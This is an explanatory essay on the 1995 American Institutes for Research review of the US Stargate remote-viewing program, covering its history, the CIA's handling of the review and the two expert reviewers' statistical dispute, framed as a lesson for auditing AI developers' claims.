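# The 1995 outside review of the Stargate psychic-spying program as a model for auditing AI developers' claims

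## What was Stargate, and why was it reviewed in 1995?

Stargate was the last code name of a United States government program that tried to gather intelligence by psychic means. Program documents spell the name "Star Gate", and it is unrelated to the later AI data-center project. The CIA began funding the work in 1972, and the program passed through several sponsors and code names. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, ran it until 1995. That year the CIA hired the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a nonprofit research contractor, to review the program, and government sponsorship ended the same year.

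AI developers also make claims based on evidence the public cannot see, and someone with a stake in the answer may be paying the outsiders who judge those claims. The CIA had such a stake in 1995 because Congress had ordered it to take over Stargate.

### Remote viewing

The program dealt mainly with "remote viewing", the claimed ability to describe a place, object or picture that one cannot perceive by ordinary means. The best-known early experiments took place at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California, under the physicists Harold Puthoff and Russell Targ. The National Academies' *Paranormal Phenomena* (1988) describes a typical session. The viewer sat in a closed room with an experimenter, and neither knew the target. Meanwhile, a few SRI staff members drove to a randomly chosen site, such as a shopping mall or the Palo Alto airport, and stayed for 15 minutes. While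 they were there, the viewer talked into a tape recorder and made drawings. When the staff returned, everyone listened to the tape and then went to the site together so that the viewer could see how well the description fitted.

A striking match between a description and a site proves little by itself, because nobody can calculate how likely it was to happen by chance. The experimenters therefore also used a blind judge, who matched descriptions to possible targets without knowing which target was correct. The judge visited each site and ranked the descriptions by how well they fit it. A description ranked first at its own site counted as a "hit". In the first formal series, nine sessions with a viewer named Pat Price, the judge scored seven hits, where chance would have given about one.

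Later experiments dropped the driving and used a photograph from *National Geographic* as the target, according to *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing*, AIR's final report (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995). The judge compared the viewer's description with a set of pictures, usually five, one of which was the target. With five pictures, a judge who guessed would rank the target first one time in five.

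Sessions for the intelligence agencies followed looser procedures. An agency sent in a question about a target, the program ran several viewings, and the staff condensed the results into a report of three or four pages. The agency decided whether the answer was any good. The program began formally asking agencies to rate accuracy and value only in 1994.

### From the CIA to the DIA

Puthoff (1996), in *CIA-Initiated Remote Viewing Program at Stanford Research Institute*, described how the CIA became involved, writing as a believer in remote viewing. In June 1972 Puthoff, then working on lasers, invited the New York artist Ingo Swann to SRI for a week of psychic demonstrations and circulated a write-up among colleagues. A few weeks later, two visitors from the CIA arrived with a copy. They were worried about Soviet security services' spending on parapsychology and wanted a laboratory outside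 the universities to study it quietly. They hid objects in a box and asked Swann to describe them. When the box held a live moth, Swann described something small, brown and leaf-like that seemed to be alive. The CIA then paid $49,909 for an eight-month pilot study.

Swann soon proposed identifying the target by latitude and longitude alone, with nobody at the site. The CIA tried this on a secret installation in West Virginia and a Soviet research center at Semipalatinsk. Puthoff reported more than twenty years later that the sponsor had confirmed much of what the viewers described in West Virginia, but the sponsor's evaluation was still classified, so readers could not check his claim.

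The CIA dropped the work in 1977. The armed services had taken an interest by then, as the DIA later told Congress in its *Senate Armed Services Committee Congressionally Directed Action*. The Navy asked whether the phenomenon existed at all. The Air Force concluded that remote viewing needed more research before it could become an effective tool. The Army went furthest. Its Intelligence and Security Command set up a unit of viewers, who first trained at SRI. In January 1985 the project moved to the DIA. *CIA Star Gate Archives*, a guide from IRVA, an association of remote viewers, lists the project's successive names, including Grill Flame, Center Lane and Sun Streak. When the DIA adopted the name Star Gate on January 31, 1991, it also moved the project out of the special category for the most closely held programs.

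At the same time, contractors did the laboratory research. SRI did it until 1989, using Army medical research money in the last years. In 1990 the work moved to Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large defense contractor. Edwin May, a physicist who had succeeded Puthoff as research director, led it there. The DIA's contract with SAIC was in effect by July 1991.

By this time the program had three parts: "operations" (viewing foreign targets for intelligence customers), "research and development" (the laboratory work), and "foreign assessment" (tracking similar work in other countries). The program was small, with ten staff positions from the DIA and three viewers in its last phase.

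The program's cost is known only roughly. May, in *Star Gate* (2014), put it at over $20 million for 1972 to 1995. The DIA's table of yearly costs for fiscal years 1980 to 1995 totals about $14.9 million, but it starts after the CIA years and apparently leaves out staff pay, so the two figures can both be right. The DIA's own numbers do not always agree. The table lists $600,000 for 1993 and $500,000 for 1994, but officials entered nothing for those years in an earlier set of answers to senators, the DIA's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence FY 1995 GDIP Budget* (1994).

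### The 1988 study by the National Research Council

The Army had already paid for one outside opinion in the mid-1980s, when its research institute for the behavioral sciences asked the National Research Council (NRC) to look at unusual ways of improving human performance, from learning during sleep to psychic powers. The NRC is the arm of the US National Academies that carries out studies for the government. Its book, *Enhancing Human Performance*, came out in 1988. Committee members visited several laboratories but based their scientific judgment on the published literature.

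That literature was thin. A survey by parapsychologists had found 28 formal experiments between 1973 and 1982, of which 15 claimed success. Only 13 of the 28 had appeared in refereed publications, and nine of those counted as successes. Puthoff and Targ had done seven of the nine, and the committee found serious flaws in all nine.

One problem was that the experimenters' statistical tests assumed the judgments were independent, which made the results look less likely to be due to chance than they were. In a series with two sites, luck would produce two hits one time in four if the judgments were independent. But a judge who has matched the first description to the first site is unlikely to match the second description to that site as well, so the outcome is nearly always two hits or none, and luck produces two hits about half the time. Puthoff and Targ had reported statistically significant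 results in five of the first six SRI experiments, but only two remained significant when another researcher redid the calculations.

The committee thought a second flaw was more damaging, and recalculating the results could not fix it. Viewers visited each site before the next session began. Ray Hyman, a psychologist who became one of AIR's two expert reviewers in 1995, gave the example of a viewer who has just visited the Hoover Tower at Stanford and will almost certainly not describe it again the next day. A judge will therefore think the second description fits the second site better than the first, even if the viewer has no psychic ability, and this effect grows over the series. This flaw could have affected eight of the nine successful experiments. In the ninth, somebody who knew the targets had translated the viewer's descriptions for the judges.

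A later experiment without these faults got a marginal result, which would not have been significant under a stricter and more usual test. The National Academies committee called the case for remote viewing "not just very weak, but virtually nonexistent", but acknowledged that the best psychic research was better than many critics assumed. It advised that if the Army wanted to go further, it should agree on a common protocol with outside scientists and have both proponents and skeptics run the experiments.

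The work went on regardless, because its supporters could contest the verdict and because it found funding. The study drew a published rebuttal, the *Reply to the National Research Council Study on Parapsychology*. More importantly, the NRC had reviewed only unclassified research, and only up to 1986. According to Mumford and colleagues, researchers carried out perhaps 50 to 100 more studies after that. May's group did a number of them under classified contracts, expressly to meet the NRC's objections. The program's supporters could therefore fairly say that the verdict did not cover their newest evidence, but hardly anyone outside could check whether that evidence was better. Army medical funds lasted through fiscal year 1989. After a year without funding, Congress added $2 million for 1991 and another $2 million for 1992.

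### What Congress ordered

In January 1994 Congress, which had kept the program going, told the DIA to plan several years of research, peer-reviewed by neutral scientists, to find out whether Stargate could show cost-effective results. The DIA had trouble finding reviewers. In its reply, *STAR GATE Program*, the Army Science Board declined to lend a member. It said its people lacked the background to judge the research in a day or two, and it feared that a reviewer would vote according to "initial prejudices". The board thought a proper review would take five to ten people and much more time. The DIA finished its plan in June 1994, but the plan went no further.

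The order that led to the AIR review came with the fiscal year 1995 budget. According to *STARGATE* (1994), the Senate Appropriations Committee gave the program another $500,000 and kept its ten positions. The senators said they were "perplexed" by the DIA leadership's reluctance to support the work, and they wanted the DIA to seek open cooperation with the corresponding Russian program. But they also asked the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA, for "a retrospective review and technical analysis" of the data from the past 20 years. The review was to include an inventory of the files at both agencies and a check on whether the program had followed earlier instructions from Congress.

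The committee also thought it was time to reconsider whether the program's existence and results should stay classified, and it asked the CIA director's declassification committee to work out which parts could become public. *Star Gate Congressionally Directed Action* (1995), a set of CIA briefing slides, quotes the senators as refusing to accept "the excuse that this somehow compromises US Intelligence".

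The conferees, the legislators who reconcile the House and Senate versions of a bill, adopted these directions and added the transfer. They reasoned that with the Cold War over, Stargate was more relevant to the CIA than to the military intelligence services. The DIA was to hand over the program's money, positions and management by July 1, 1995.

Congress had asked what twenty years of data were worth, and the DIA sent in its share of the retrospective review in March 1995, under a covering memo by Long (1995), a DIA staff director. Its technical analysis came from material supplied by SAIC, the contractor that had produced much of the data. The DIA passed along SAIC's view that the evidence for remote viewing met "all recognized statistical and methodological criteria" and that neither poor design nor fraud could explain it.

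The released text of the senators' order does not require an outside reviewer, but the CIA's *Declassification and Cooperation in Response to Congressionally Directed STAR GATE Program Review* (1995) already describes plans for an expert panel that would work from unclassified papers and publish its advice. The agency also got a Senate staff member to agree that no resources would move until the panel had finished. The NRC refused the job in May, citing its earlier study, and in June the CIA signed a contract with AIR.

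### Review, audit, replication and test

Congress asked for a retrospective review, in which the reviewer examines the records of past work and talks to the people who did it, but runs no new experiments. Such a reviewer can find a mistake in an old experiment but can't add a control that the experimenters left out. AIR's panel had about 80 publications to read, and AIR staff interviewed seven representatives of customer agencies, three viewers and the program manager. The CIA told AIR to base its findings on what the two agencies provided.

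In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public information checks whether an organization's claims are true or its practices meet a standard. The NRC committee saw none of the classified research, so it could not have audited the government's program. AIR came closer to an audit because the CIA and the DIA opened files to it. An auditor may review old records, as AIR did, but may also inspect current practices or ask for new trials.

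In a replication, researchers repeat an earlier experiment using the same method and collect new data to see whether they get the same result. Replication works best when the researchers have no attachment to the first result, so the NRC wanted skeptics as well as proponents to follow the common protocol.

A test is more direct, because the checker sets a task and sees whether the person or system can do it. The CIA's visitors tested Swann by putting a moth in a box, though not very rigorously, since Puthoff mentioned no rule set beforehand for what counted as a correct answer. AIR ran no tests or replications in 1995. The SAIC contract had expired on December 31, 1994, and the viewers' operations stopped in the spring, before AIR signed its contract.

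## How did the CIA choose the reviewer, and did it fix the outcome?

The CIA's first choice for the review was the NRC. The agency's Office of Research and Development (ORD) was responsible for the review, and the CIA's executive director approved ORD's plan in late January 1995. In a March 6 agreement with the Army institute that had commissioned the 1988 study, ORD called the NRC "the single best organization to perform the mandated review" (*Memorandum of Agreement between ARI and ORD*, 1995). The NRC had a charter from Congress and could easily recruit leading experts. The Army institute already had a contract with the NRC, so ORD could send its money through the Army instead of negotiating its own contract. ORD expected to spend less than $300,000.

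The July 1 deadline for the transfer left about three months for the review, but early talks with the NRC and the Army suggested that it needed at least six, so ORD decided to ask for an extension. Its draft terms of reference called for an "unbiased" panel that would read fewer than 50 "sponsor-selected" studies, so the CIA would have picked the evidence as well as the reviewer.

In mid-March the NRC approached four reviewers, and all four agreed to serve, according to the CIA's *Star Gate Transfer Chronology* (1995). Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, and John Palmer, a parapsychologist, had co-written the rebuttal to the NRC's 1988 study. Ray Hyman of the University of Oregon had sat on the committee that produced the study, and James Alcock, a Canadian psychologist, had written a background paper for it. The panel would have had two members sympathetic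 to the research and two skeptics.

The NRC's governing board was to consider the proposal on May 16. ORD understood that the chances of approval were "very high", according to the CIA's *Star Gate Transfer Update* (1995), and had already sent the money to the Pentagon. But on May 1 the NRC turned the proposal down without putting it to the board.

The NRC explained why it declined the review in a letter dated May 5, which the CIA later released as *Letter from NRC*. The NRC said its strength was in evaluating whole fields of research, and that setting up a committee for a limited set of studies did "not seem warranted so soon after the last report". The letter also restated the 1988 committee's verdict that the case for remote viewing was "virtually nonexistent". ORD officials repeatedly quoted those words in memos as if the NRC had just answered the CIA's question, but the NRC was declining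 to look at the newer and classified research that its 1988 study had left out.

### From the NRC to AIR

ORD's contacts at the NRC suggested David Goslin, the president of AIR, and ORD met Goslin and senior AIR staff on May 2. The same day, an ORD official wrote a memo, *Star Gate Review Contract* (1995), recommending that AIR be hired. Goslin had been the senior executive of the NRC's commission on behavioral sciences for seven years and, the official noted, "was directly involved" in the 1988 study. AIR believed it could hire every reviewer the NRC had contacted, "if we want that", and finish in half the time for less money. It would also hire anyone the CIA recommended as a consultant. ORD planned a "sole-source" contract, so no other organization would compete for the work.

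The official acknowledged that the finished study would carry AIR's name and not the NRC's, but expected it to be "substantively equivalent". This probably meant that AIR would deliver the same kind of study that ORD had planned with the NRC, although it could also be read as a prediction that AIR would reach the NRC's 1988 conclusion again. The memo is about replacing one contractor with another, and AIR was offering the same reviewers, two of whom had attacked the 1988 study in print.

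Goslin's history is harder to explain away. The official treated it only as a qualification and did not mention a possible conflict of interest. But Goslin had overseen the 1988 study, which the program's supporters had disputed for seven years, and he would now coordinate the next one. AIR disclosed his earlier role in the first chapter of the final report, where Mumford and colleagues wrote that the 1988 review took place under his "overall direction". A few pages later they gave AIR's "neutrality with respect to the subject matter" as one reason the CIA had hired it. Goslin had been an administrator, and the committee had reached the verdict on remote viewing, but a more cautious client would have asked someone else to coordinate the new review.

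In mid-May, the week after the NRC's letter arrived and before the CIA had signed anything, ORD's director sent the CIA's deputy director for science and technology a memo proposing to drop the review. ORD's director saw a "very strong possibility that AIR will merely reach the same conclusion" as the NRC, but left out the word "virtually" when quoting that conclusion and so described the case for remote viewing as "nonexistent". Neither the CIA's spies nor its analysts wanted the program in their directorates. The director therefore recommended that the CIA conclude "without further review" that Stargate was unlikely to be of value, and ask Congress to agree that the agency should not take it. If the director's superiors still wanted a review, ORD was ready to hire AIR.

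The CIA went ahead with the review. ORD briefed seven staff members of the Senate intelligence committee on May 22, and three days later AIR faxed *A Proposal to Review the Remote Viewing Program* (1995). The CIA and AIR signed the contract on June 1.

### What the contract asked for

In a three-page *Statement of Work* (1995), ORD asked AIR to assemble an "objective, unbiased" panel and find out whether the program achieved its aim: "does it facilitate the collection of intelligence?" The panel was also to judge the research, consider whether changes would improve results, and recommend what to do next. AIR's senior staff would give 15 days of extra advice, including a draft plan for running the program if the review justified one. ORD expected the study to take less than half a year of one person's work and to end by late September.

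The wording about evidence had changed since the draft terms for the NRC, and the panel could now choose its own reports from an annotated list. ORD still controlled publication. The review would be unclassified, but AIR could not release it until the sponsoring agencies had heard the results.

The panel also shrank, and only Utts and Hyman remained of the NRC's four reviewers. Lincoln Moses, a retired Stanford statistician, gave statistical advice. Two AIR psychologists with no background in parapsychology, Michael Mumford and Andrew Rose, joined them to provide a neutral view of the methods, and Goslin coordinated. Utts and Hyman would each write a review, read the other's and reply. If they still disagreed, AIR's staff would decide. Officials wrote in CIA briefing slides that "AIR arbitrated final conclusions". With one supporter and one skeptic on the panel, AIR effectively had the casting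 vote, so it mattered a good deal who ran AIR and who paid it.

The first documents reached AIR on June 14. *Unclassified Star Gate and Related Documents Available for Review by AIR Committee* (1995), which ORD had drawn up two weeks earlier, lists 88 reports, not counting published literature. Nine by SRI and 32 by SAIC came from the program's office, 35 were SRI reports from which the DIA had removed classified passages, and 12 came from Edwin May's files. The panel first met on July 25, at AIR's office in Palo Alto.

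That left a little over nine weeks. On August 28 Hyman sent in a draft, *Remote Viewing Evaluation* (1995), which he called "the tentative outcome of a quick first pass". His finished review is dated September 11. AIR sent the CIA a draft of the whole report on September 22 and the final version on September 29.

### Edwin May's charge

The most serious accusation against the review came from May, the scientist whose work it had examined. *The American-Institutes-for-Research Review of the Department of Defense Star Gate Program* (May, 1996) argued that the CIA had reached its conclusion about intelligence use before the evaluation began. May accused the CIA of restricting the research and operational records to exclude positive findings, and of deliberately not interviewing important figures from the program's history. May also said the agency had ignored earlier Defense Department reviews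 and started from the NRC's study, which May considered flawed. May accepted that the CIA might have had good political and administrative reasons to refuse the program, but thought those reasons had determined the result.

When May wrote this, ORD's internal memos were still secret. The CIA released the most revealing ones in 2004, and they show that May was right about the agency's preference. They include the memo written in May and another dated June 7, six days after AIR signed. In the June memo, ORD's director thought AIR would probably find the remote viewing operations "without utility". The director would "strongly recommend termination of the entire effort" if anyone demanded an answer before the review was finished.

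The director had reasons to expect a negative answer. The Defense Department's inspector general had urged the DIA to end the program in 1989, and the problems behind that advice seemed to remain. Intelligence agencies were not sending enough questions to keep the viewers busy. The DIA's own customers had evaluated nearly 100 remote viewing products and given none the top rating for value. The director also promised that if AIR recommended continuing, the CIA would propose a plan for using the program's staff. Expecting a negative answer because customers were unhappy does not necessarily mean the director arranged one, but the memo does show that ORD was not a neutral client.

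A list of *Suggestions* (1995) for AIR's criteria, dated June 12, has a similar slant in one place. Most of its questions are ordinary, such as whether the researchers had been as rigorous as other sciences expect and whether remote viewing was useful outside the laboratory. But its unnamed author also wrote that the field had been "the frequent domain of charlatans" and asked whether scientists now understood it well enough to prevent fraud.

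May's complaint about missing evidence is weak where the laboratory research is concerned. ORD asked May to pick the ten reports that made the best case for remote viewing, which he was "happy to do", according to his June 14 memo, *Project Evaluation* (1995), and the reviewers did get the program's own choice of its best work. By mid-August the panel had also received every classified document it had requested, after declassification, according to the CIA's *Update on ORD Response to Star Gate CDA* (1995). Selection could still have happened earlier, because the panel could request only documents it knew about. A contractor working for ORD had gone through a bibliography of 266 items and noted how valuable each might be for the review, as he reported in a May 30 payment request.

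The complaint is stronger for the intelligence operations. Congress had asked about twenty years of data, but AIR, working within limits the CIA had set on the evidence, judged usefulness mainly from recent customer ratings and interviews. The West Virginia and Semipalatinsk sessions of the 1970s, which supporters regard as some of the program's best, played little part.

Earlier Defense Department reviews might not have helped the program, given what the inspector general had recommended in 1989. Starting from the NRC's study both hurt and helped the program. Mumford and colleagues described their task as evaluating research done since the NRC's report, a narrower job than Congress had ordered, but they asked the panel to pay special attention to the strongest studies and to new experiments that corrected the earlier faults. Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*,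 also described a broader assignment, which included the SRI work from 1973 onward.

The CIA influenced the result most plainly by choosing the questions. It told AIR to assess scientific validity and usefulness to the government separately, so AIR could accept that the laboratory results beat chance and still advise closing the program. This was sensible for an intelligence agency, since a psychic ability could be real but useless for its work.

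### May's own part in the review

May was closer to the review than the accusation suggests. On March 7, an ORD official drafted a *Request to Initiate Tasking of Edwin C. May* (1995), with a proposed fee. A second draft memo, *Tasking of Edwin C. May of SAIC to Facilitate Government Program Review* (1995), followed on April 17 and requested money for May's "administrative and consultative work", though the CIA has blacked out the amount. The official stressed that ORD would not pay for new research.

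In a draft *Tasking Statement*, apparently meant for May, ORD wanted its consultant, besides finding documents, to attend meetings with the panel, travel to Washington three times, and advise the panel's writers on the documents on request. ORD wrote this when it still expected the NRC to do the review. An unsent letter attached to the CIA's *Status of Contractor Reports and Annotated Bibliographies* (1995) already refers to "the terms of your contract" and asks May to judge which missing reports would be valuable to the review.

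So the CIA planned to pay May, the program's lead scientist, to help outsiders evaluate the program. Reviewers of old research need help from someone who knows the files, and May could explain the experiments better than anyone. But the arrangement also gave someone with a large stake in the outcome regular access to the reviewers. If May's fee had been the only payment to become public, skeptics could have accused the CIA of rigging the review in favor of remote viewing.

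At the time, May did not seem to think that anyone had rigged the review. In a memo of June 6, also called *Project Evaluation* (1995), he welcomed an "in-depth, comprehensive, and fair evaluation" and suggested how to run it. On September 21, the day before AIR delivered its draft, he sent ORD another memo, *Publicity and things* (1995). Utts had been "in close contact" by phone and had described both expert reviews to him in outline. May asked for a chance to publish a commentary alongside them, "even if the reviews are generally favorable". AIR's final report does not include one.

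May knew from these calls what Utts and Hyman thought of the laboratory work, but he had not seen AIR's conclusions, which were much less favorable to the program. That may explain the change of tone between September and the 1996 article. May later shifted his emphasis again. In *The Star Gate Archives*, a 2026 review of a volume of program documents, Mörck reports that May and co-editor Sonali Marwaha now stress budget cuts and outside scrutiny of the CIA as reasons for the closure.

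### Who wrote AIR's report?

A contractor working for the CIA helped write AIR's report, according to the payment request he sent the agency on September 19, 1995. He said he had helped with the "preparation (writing), review and editing" of the interim and final versions. He had also attended the meetings of AIR, its panel and ORD, he said, and had taken part in "the review and editing of all unclassified reports" by all three.

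The CIA has blacked out the names in a series of payment requests, but the tasks are lettered A to D and appear to belong to one contract. If so, the same man compiled the bibliographies from which the panel chose its documents and later helped write AIR's report. In between, he wrote the CIA's own study of whether remote viewing was useful, as his request of August 7 shows. For that study he analyzed more than 40 operational tasks that customers had scored and used interviews at four of the customer organizations. AIR then re-examined the study as part of its supposedly outside evaluation, so he was in a position to help edit AIR's assessment of his own work.

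Some of this may have an innocent explanation. A contractor who knew the files could correct names and dates, and somebody had to check that an unclassified report contained no secrets. ORD also seems to have planned the arrangement before it had AIR in mind. It wrote its *Request to Amend Independent Contract* (1995) on March 7, and in his September statement the contractor still described AIR as the "replacement organization for the NRC". In that statement, which was also a bill, he claimed to have helped with the final version. AIR dated that version ten days later, so he may have been repeating the wording of his contract or charging for work still under way. He did not specify which passages he had written or changed.

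The sponsor's influence might show in the differences between AIR's draft, *An Evaluation of the Remote Viewing Program* (1995), and the report it issued a week later. Someone marked up the draft by hand. According to the draft's executive summary, the experiments failed to identify "the sources or origins of the remote viewing phenomenon". The final version changed this to "the origins or nature" of the phenomenon and added "if, indeed, it exists at all". A similar sentence in the summary's conclusions gained the words "assuming it exists".

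Both additions make the report sound more skeptical. They also remove an inconsistency, because the draft referred to the phenomenon as if it were real just after explaining that nobody had clearly shown it was. The findings are the same in both versions. The laboratory results were better than chance, their cause is unclear, and no agency had ever used the information to guide an operation. In both, AIR advises against continuing to use remote viewing in intelligence work. Only minor wording changed in the first chapter, which includes AIR's account of what the CIA asked it to do.

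It is not clear who asked for the additions. In a covering letter sent to the CIA with two copies of the draft, Mumford (1995) wrote that "The conclusions are solid" but that "Ray and Jessica" (Hyman and Utts, the panel's two experts) still had to check the material. Hyman, Utts, AIR's staff and the CIA could all have suggested changes during the following week. The order of events is troubling in itself, because the CIA received the conclusions, and was told they were solid, before the two experts had checked the text.

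The comparison also cannot settle whether the contractor changed a conclusion. Three days before AIR sent the draft, he described his help with the writing, so the draft could already have included his contributions. Finding out would require AIR's earlier drafts and the names of the people who edited them.

### A preference, and the findings it might have changed

Even if the CIA had wanted to push the review toward a negative answer, it would have had little room to do so in the part about laboratory research. Utts, an open supporter, wrote one of the two expert reviews. Hers takes up 41 pages and Hyman's 36, and AIR gave her four more for a reply. AIR printed both reviews in full, so anyone can compare them with the conclusions it drew from them. The CIA made the report public on November 28, 1995, and later released many of the studies, along with the memos that embarrass it.

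Paul Smith, a former Army remote viewer and critic of the review, inadvertently strengthened this defense when he complained in The Anomalist that AIR's employees had contributed little to the research evaluation beyond a short summary at the end. His criticism of their effort is fair, but it also means that a sponsor who edited AIR's part of the chapter could have changed only a few pages, which readers could check against the long reviews printed before them.

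The part about intelligence operations had much weaker protection. AIR printed no expert review by a supporter of the operational work, and the CIA helped to produce the evidence. ORD reported in August that it had completed the customer interviews, but later briefing slides attribute them to AIR, "with CIA present". In both accounts, CIA staff were present when customers gave their opinions of a program whose future the CIA had to decide. A customer who knew that the CIA did not want Stargate might have been less willing to praise it, though no released memo shows that this happened.

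So the CIA had a preference and the means to act on it in the part of the review that mattered most to the decision, but this doesn't prove that it changed a finding. There is no known instruction to AIR to reach a particular conclusion, and no known draft that reached a different one. ORD's own proposal to skip the review is mild evidence against a fix, because an office sure it could control the answer would have had less reason to avoid the review.

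The best independent check on the operational finding is May's September 21 memo, written before May had seen AIR's report. It said that apart from "some obvious 'successes'" the operational use of remote viewing had mostly not produced useful data. May blamed the unit's methods for its "apparent failure" and was optimistic that better ones would work, a hope AIR and the CIA did not share. May, the program's chief scientist, later accused the CIA of fixing the conclusion in advance, but had already privately come close to the same conclusion about the program's record as a source of intelligence.

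## What did the two reviewers find, and why did they disagree?

Utts, the supporter on AIR's panel, and Hyman, the skeptic, both thought that the results of the program's recent experiments were too far above chance to be luck, and that the experimenters had corrected the worst faults of the 1970s work. But Utts concluded that psychic ability was an established fact, while Hyman thought that nobody yet knew what the experiments had detected.

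### How the experiments worked

SAIC, the contractor that did the laboratory research in the program's last years, ran ten experiments between 1992 and 1994, six of them on remote viewing. Utts (1996), in *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, the journal version of her review for AIR, described the usual procedure. The experimenters chose a target at random from a pool, most often a set of 100 photographs from *National Geographic*. In one experiment, they laid the photograph on a table while the viewer sat in another room and tried to describe it. A judge who didn't know which picture was the target then ranked five pictures, the target and four decoys, from the best match (1) to the worst (5). The target's rank was the score for the session.

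The random choice of target makes the score meaningful. A viewer may describe water in every session, and a judge may favor pictures of bridges, but neither habit helps if each of the five pictures is equally likely to be the target. Memorizing the whole pool doesn't help a viewer either. A nearly perfect drawing gets the same rank of 1 as a vague one that fits the target only slightly better than it fits the decoys, so the scoring somewhat undervalues good viewers.

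If only chance is at work, the target is equally likely to get each rank from 1 to 5, so the average rank over many sessions is 3. The squared distances of the five ranks from 3 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which average 2. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is therefore √2, or about 1.41. Utts measured success by the effect size, which is the number of standard deviations by which the average rank beats 3:

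effect size = (3 − average rank) / √2

Chance gives an effect size of 0, and the highest possible value is 1.41, when the judge ranks every target first. By convention, social scientists call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In these experiments, a small effect means an average rank of about 2.72 instead of the 3 expected by chance, a difference nobody would notice by watching a few sessions.

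The effect size does not grow with the number of sessions, but the evidence against luck does. Utts gave the example of a method for conceiving boys. If 70 of 100 babies turn out to be boys, luck is a very unlikely explanation (about one chance in 10,000), whereas 7 boys out of 10 would surprise nobody, although the rate is the same. The average of many sessions varies less than a single session does, and for n independent sessions its standard deviation is √2/√n. The z-score, which statisticians use to judge whether luck could explain a result, measures the distance from chance in these smaller units:

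z = (3 − average rank) / (√2/√n) = effect size × √n

In SAIC's most successful experiment, the judge gave the targets an average rank of 2.22 over 90 sessions, an effect size of 0.55. Multiplying the effect size by the square root of the number of sessions gives a z of 5.22, the figure Utts reported. The same formula reproduces the p-values she listed for all six experiments. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed by chance alone.

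| Experiment | What SAIC wanted to know | Sessions | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does it help to have a sender, or to use video clips as targets? | 200 | 0.124 | 0.040 |
| 4 | Can remote viewing carry coded messages? | 40 | −0.067 | 0.664 |
| 5 | Can three novices do it? | 24 | 0.088 | 0.333 |
| 6 | Does it work in dreams that the dreamer controls? | 21 | 0.368 | 0.046 |
| 9 | Do brain waves respond to a distant target? | 70 | 0.303 | 0.006 |
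| 10 | Do better-chosen video clips work as well as photographs? | 90 | 0.550 | 0.00000009 |

The six experiments have an average effect size of 0.23 over 445 sessions when every session counts equally, as Utts said. Experiment 4 used three decoys instead of four, which changes the chance average but hardly affects the total. An effect size of 0.23 corresponds to an average rank of about 2.67 and a z of about 4.85, which would happen by chance roughly once in 1.6 million tries. Utts gave an effect size of 0.209 over 770 sessions for SRI's older remote viewing work, which makes z about 5.8.

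So luck is a poor explanation for SAIC's results, but its success was uneven. Experiment 10 had 90 sessions, a fifth of the total, and supplied nearly half of the total effect. Without it, the average effect falls to 0.15 and z to about 2.8. Leaving out the best experiment after seeing the results is unfair to the program, but it shows how much the case depended on that experiment.

### Utts's case for psychic ability

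Utts first relied on the size of the record. Her review, as Mumford and colleagues printed it, cites an analysis of all 154 experiments SRI ran from 1973 to 1988, with more than 26,000 trials. Such results would occur by chance less than once in 10²⁰ tries. Most of the trials were guesses among a few fixed choices, and just over a thousand were laboratory remote viewings. Utts had co-written this analysis with May, so she was partly judging her own work.

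Utts thought the repeated success of the same people counted against a fault in the method, because a fault would have helped everyone and not just a talented few. At SRI, six experienced viewers had an effect size of 0.385 over 196 sessions, against 0.164 for novices. Two of the six later took part in four of the SAIC experiments and had overall effect sizes of 0.35 and 0.34.

Utts also looked for such faults. Her list of eight safeguards included rules that nobody who knew the target could have contact with the viewer until the description was secured, or with the judge until the judging was over. The judge had to use a duplicate set of photographs, in case fingerprints gave the target away, and the experimenters had to fix the number of sessions in advance. Utts used Experiment 1 as her worked example and found its precautions adequate, although she had to ask May about several that the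 written reports left out.

Utts drew a further argument from Experiment 1, in which photographs produced an effect size of about 0.25 and video clips produced results exactly at chance. SAIC had chosen the type of target at random for each session and followed almost identical procedures for both, so a hidden flaw would have had to raise scores for photographs but not for video clips.

Finally, Utts pointed to "ganzfeld" experiments at other laboratories, which she acknowledged had not done sound remote viewing experiments. In a ganzfeld experiment, a receiver relaxes into a mildly altered state, usually while a sender looks at the target, and then picks the target from four choices. The hit rate expected by chance is 25 percent. Researchers reported hit rates of 32 percent over 329 sessions in Princeton, 37 percent over 124 in Amsterdam, 33 percent over 97 in Edinburgh and 33 percent over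 100 in North Carolina. The effect sizes ranged from 0.17 to 0.26, close to those of SRI and SAIC. Utts argued that fraud or error could explain all this only if each kind of experiment had a different fault and each fault happened to produce an effect of about the same size.

Jessica Utts concluded that, by the ordinary standards of science, psychic ability had been established. She thought it would be "wasteful of valuable resources" to keep looking for proof, and that researchers should instead find out how the ability worked.

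### Hyman's objections

Hyman concluded that luck, selective reporting and misuse of statistical tests were unlikely to explain the results, and he admitted that he could not name a flaw that would. He wrote that the case for psychic ability "seems better than it ever has been". But he disagreed with Utts about what to conclude from this.

Hyman pointed out that parapsychologists define psychic ability by elimination, inferring it when results beat chance and they have ruled out every ordinary cause. The inference may be wrong if they miss one, and nobody can be sure of having thought of them all, especially in a new kind of experiment that no other laboratory has tried. He compared such an experiment to new software, whose bugs appear only after people have used it for a while.

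This can sound like an excuse for never accepting anything, and Paul Smith, the former Army remote viewer, read it that way. In *Scraps & Crumbs*, the third part of his commentary on the review, he objected that Hyman wanted everyone to wait indefinitely for flaws nobody had found, and that Hyman's historical examples were decades-old cases of fraud.

Hyman did have such cases. In the early days of psychical research, leading investigators believed that two men named Smith and Blackburn had demonstrated telepathy under conditions that ruled out trickery, until Blackburn explained how they had done the trick. A more recent example did not involve fraud. When Hyman examined raw data from the ganzfeld experiments in Princeton, he found that receivers beat chance only when the picture had already been a target in an earlier session. It is hard to see why a psychic sense would work like that.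 Hyman suspected a fault in the procedure, though he acknowledged that the pattern did not prove one. The psychologist Daryl Bem, who had supplied the data, took it as another peculiarity of psychic ability.

Hyman also doubted that similar effect sizes in different laboratories meant that the researchers had found the same thing. An effect size measures only how far results differ from chance, and many causes can produce the same difference. The averages also depended partly on which experimenters had run the most sessions. In an earlier group of 28 ganzfeld studies, one experimenter had contributed almost half of the sessions, and another had obtained only negative effects.

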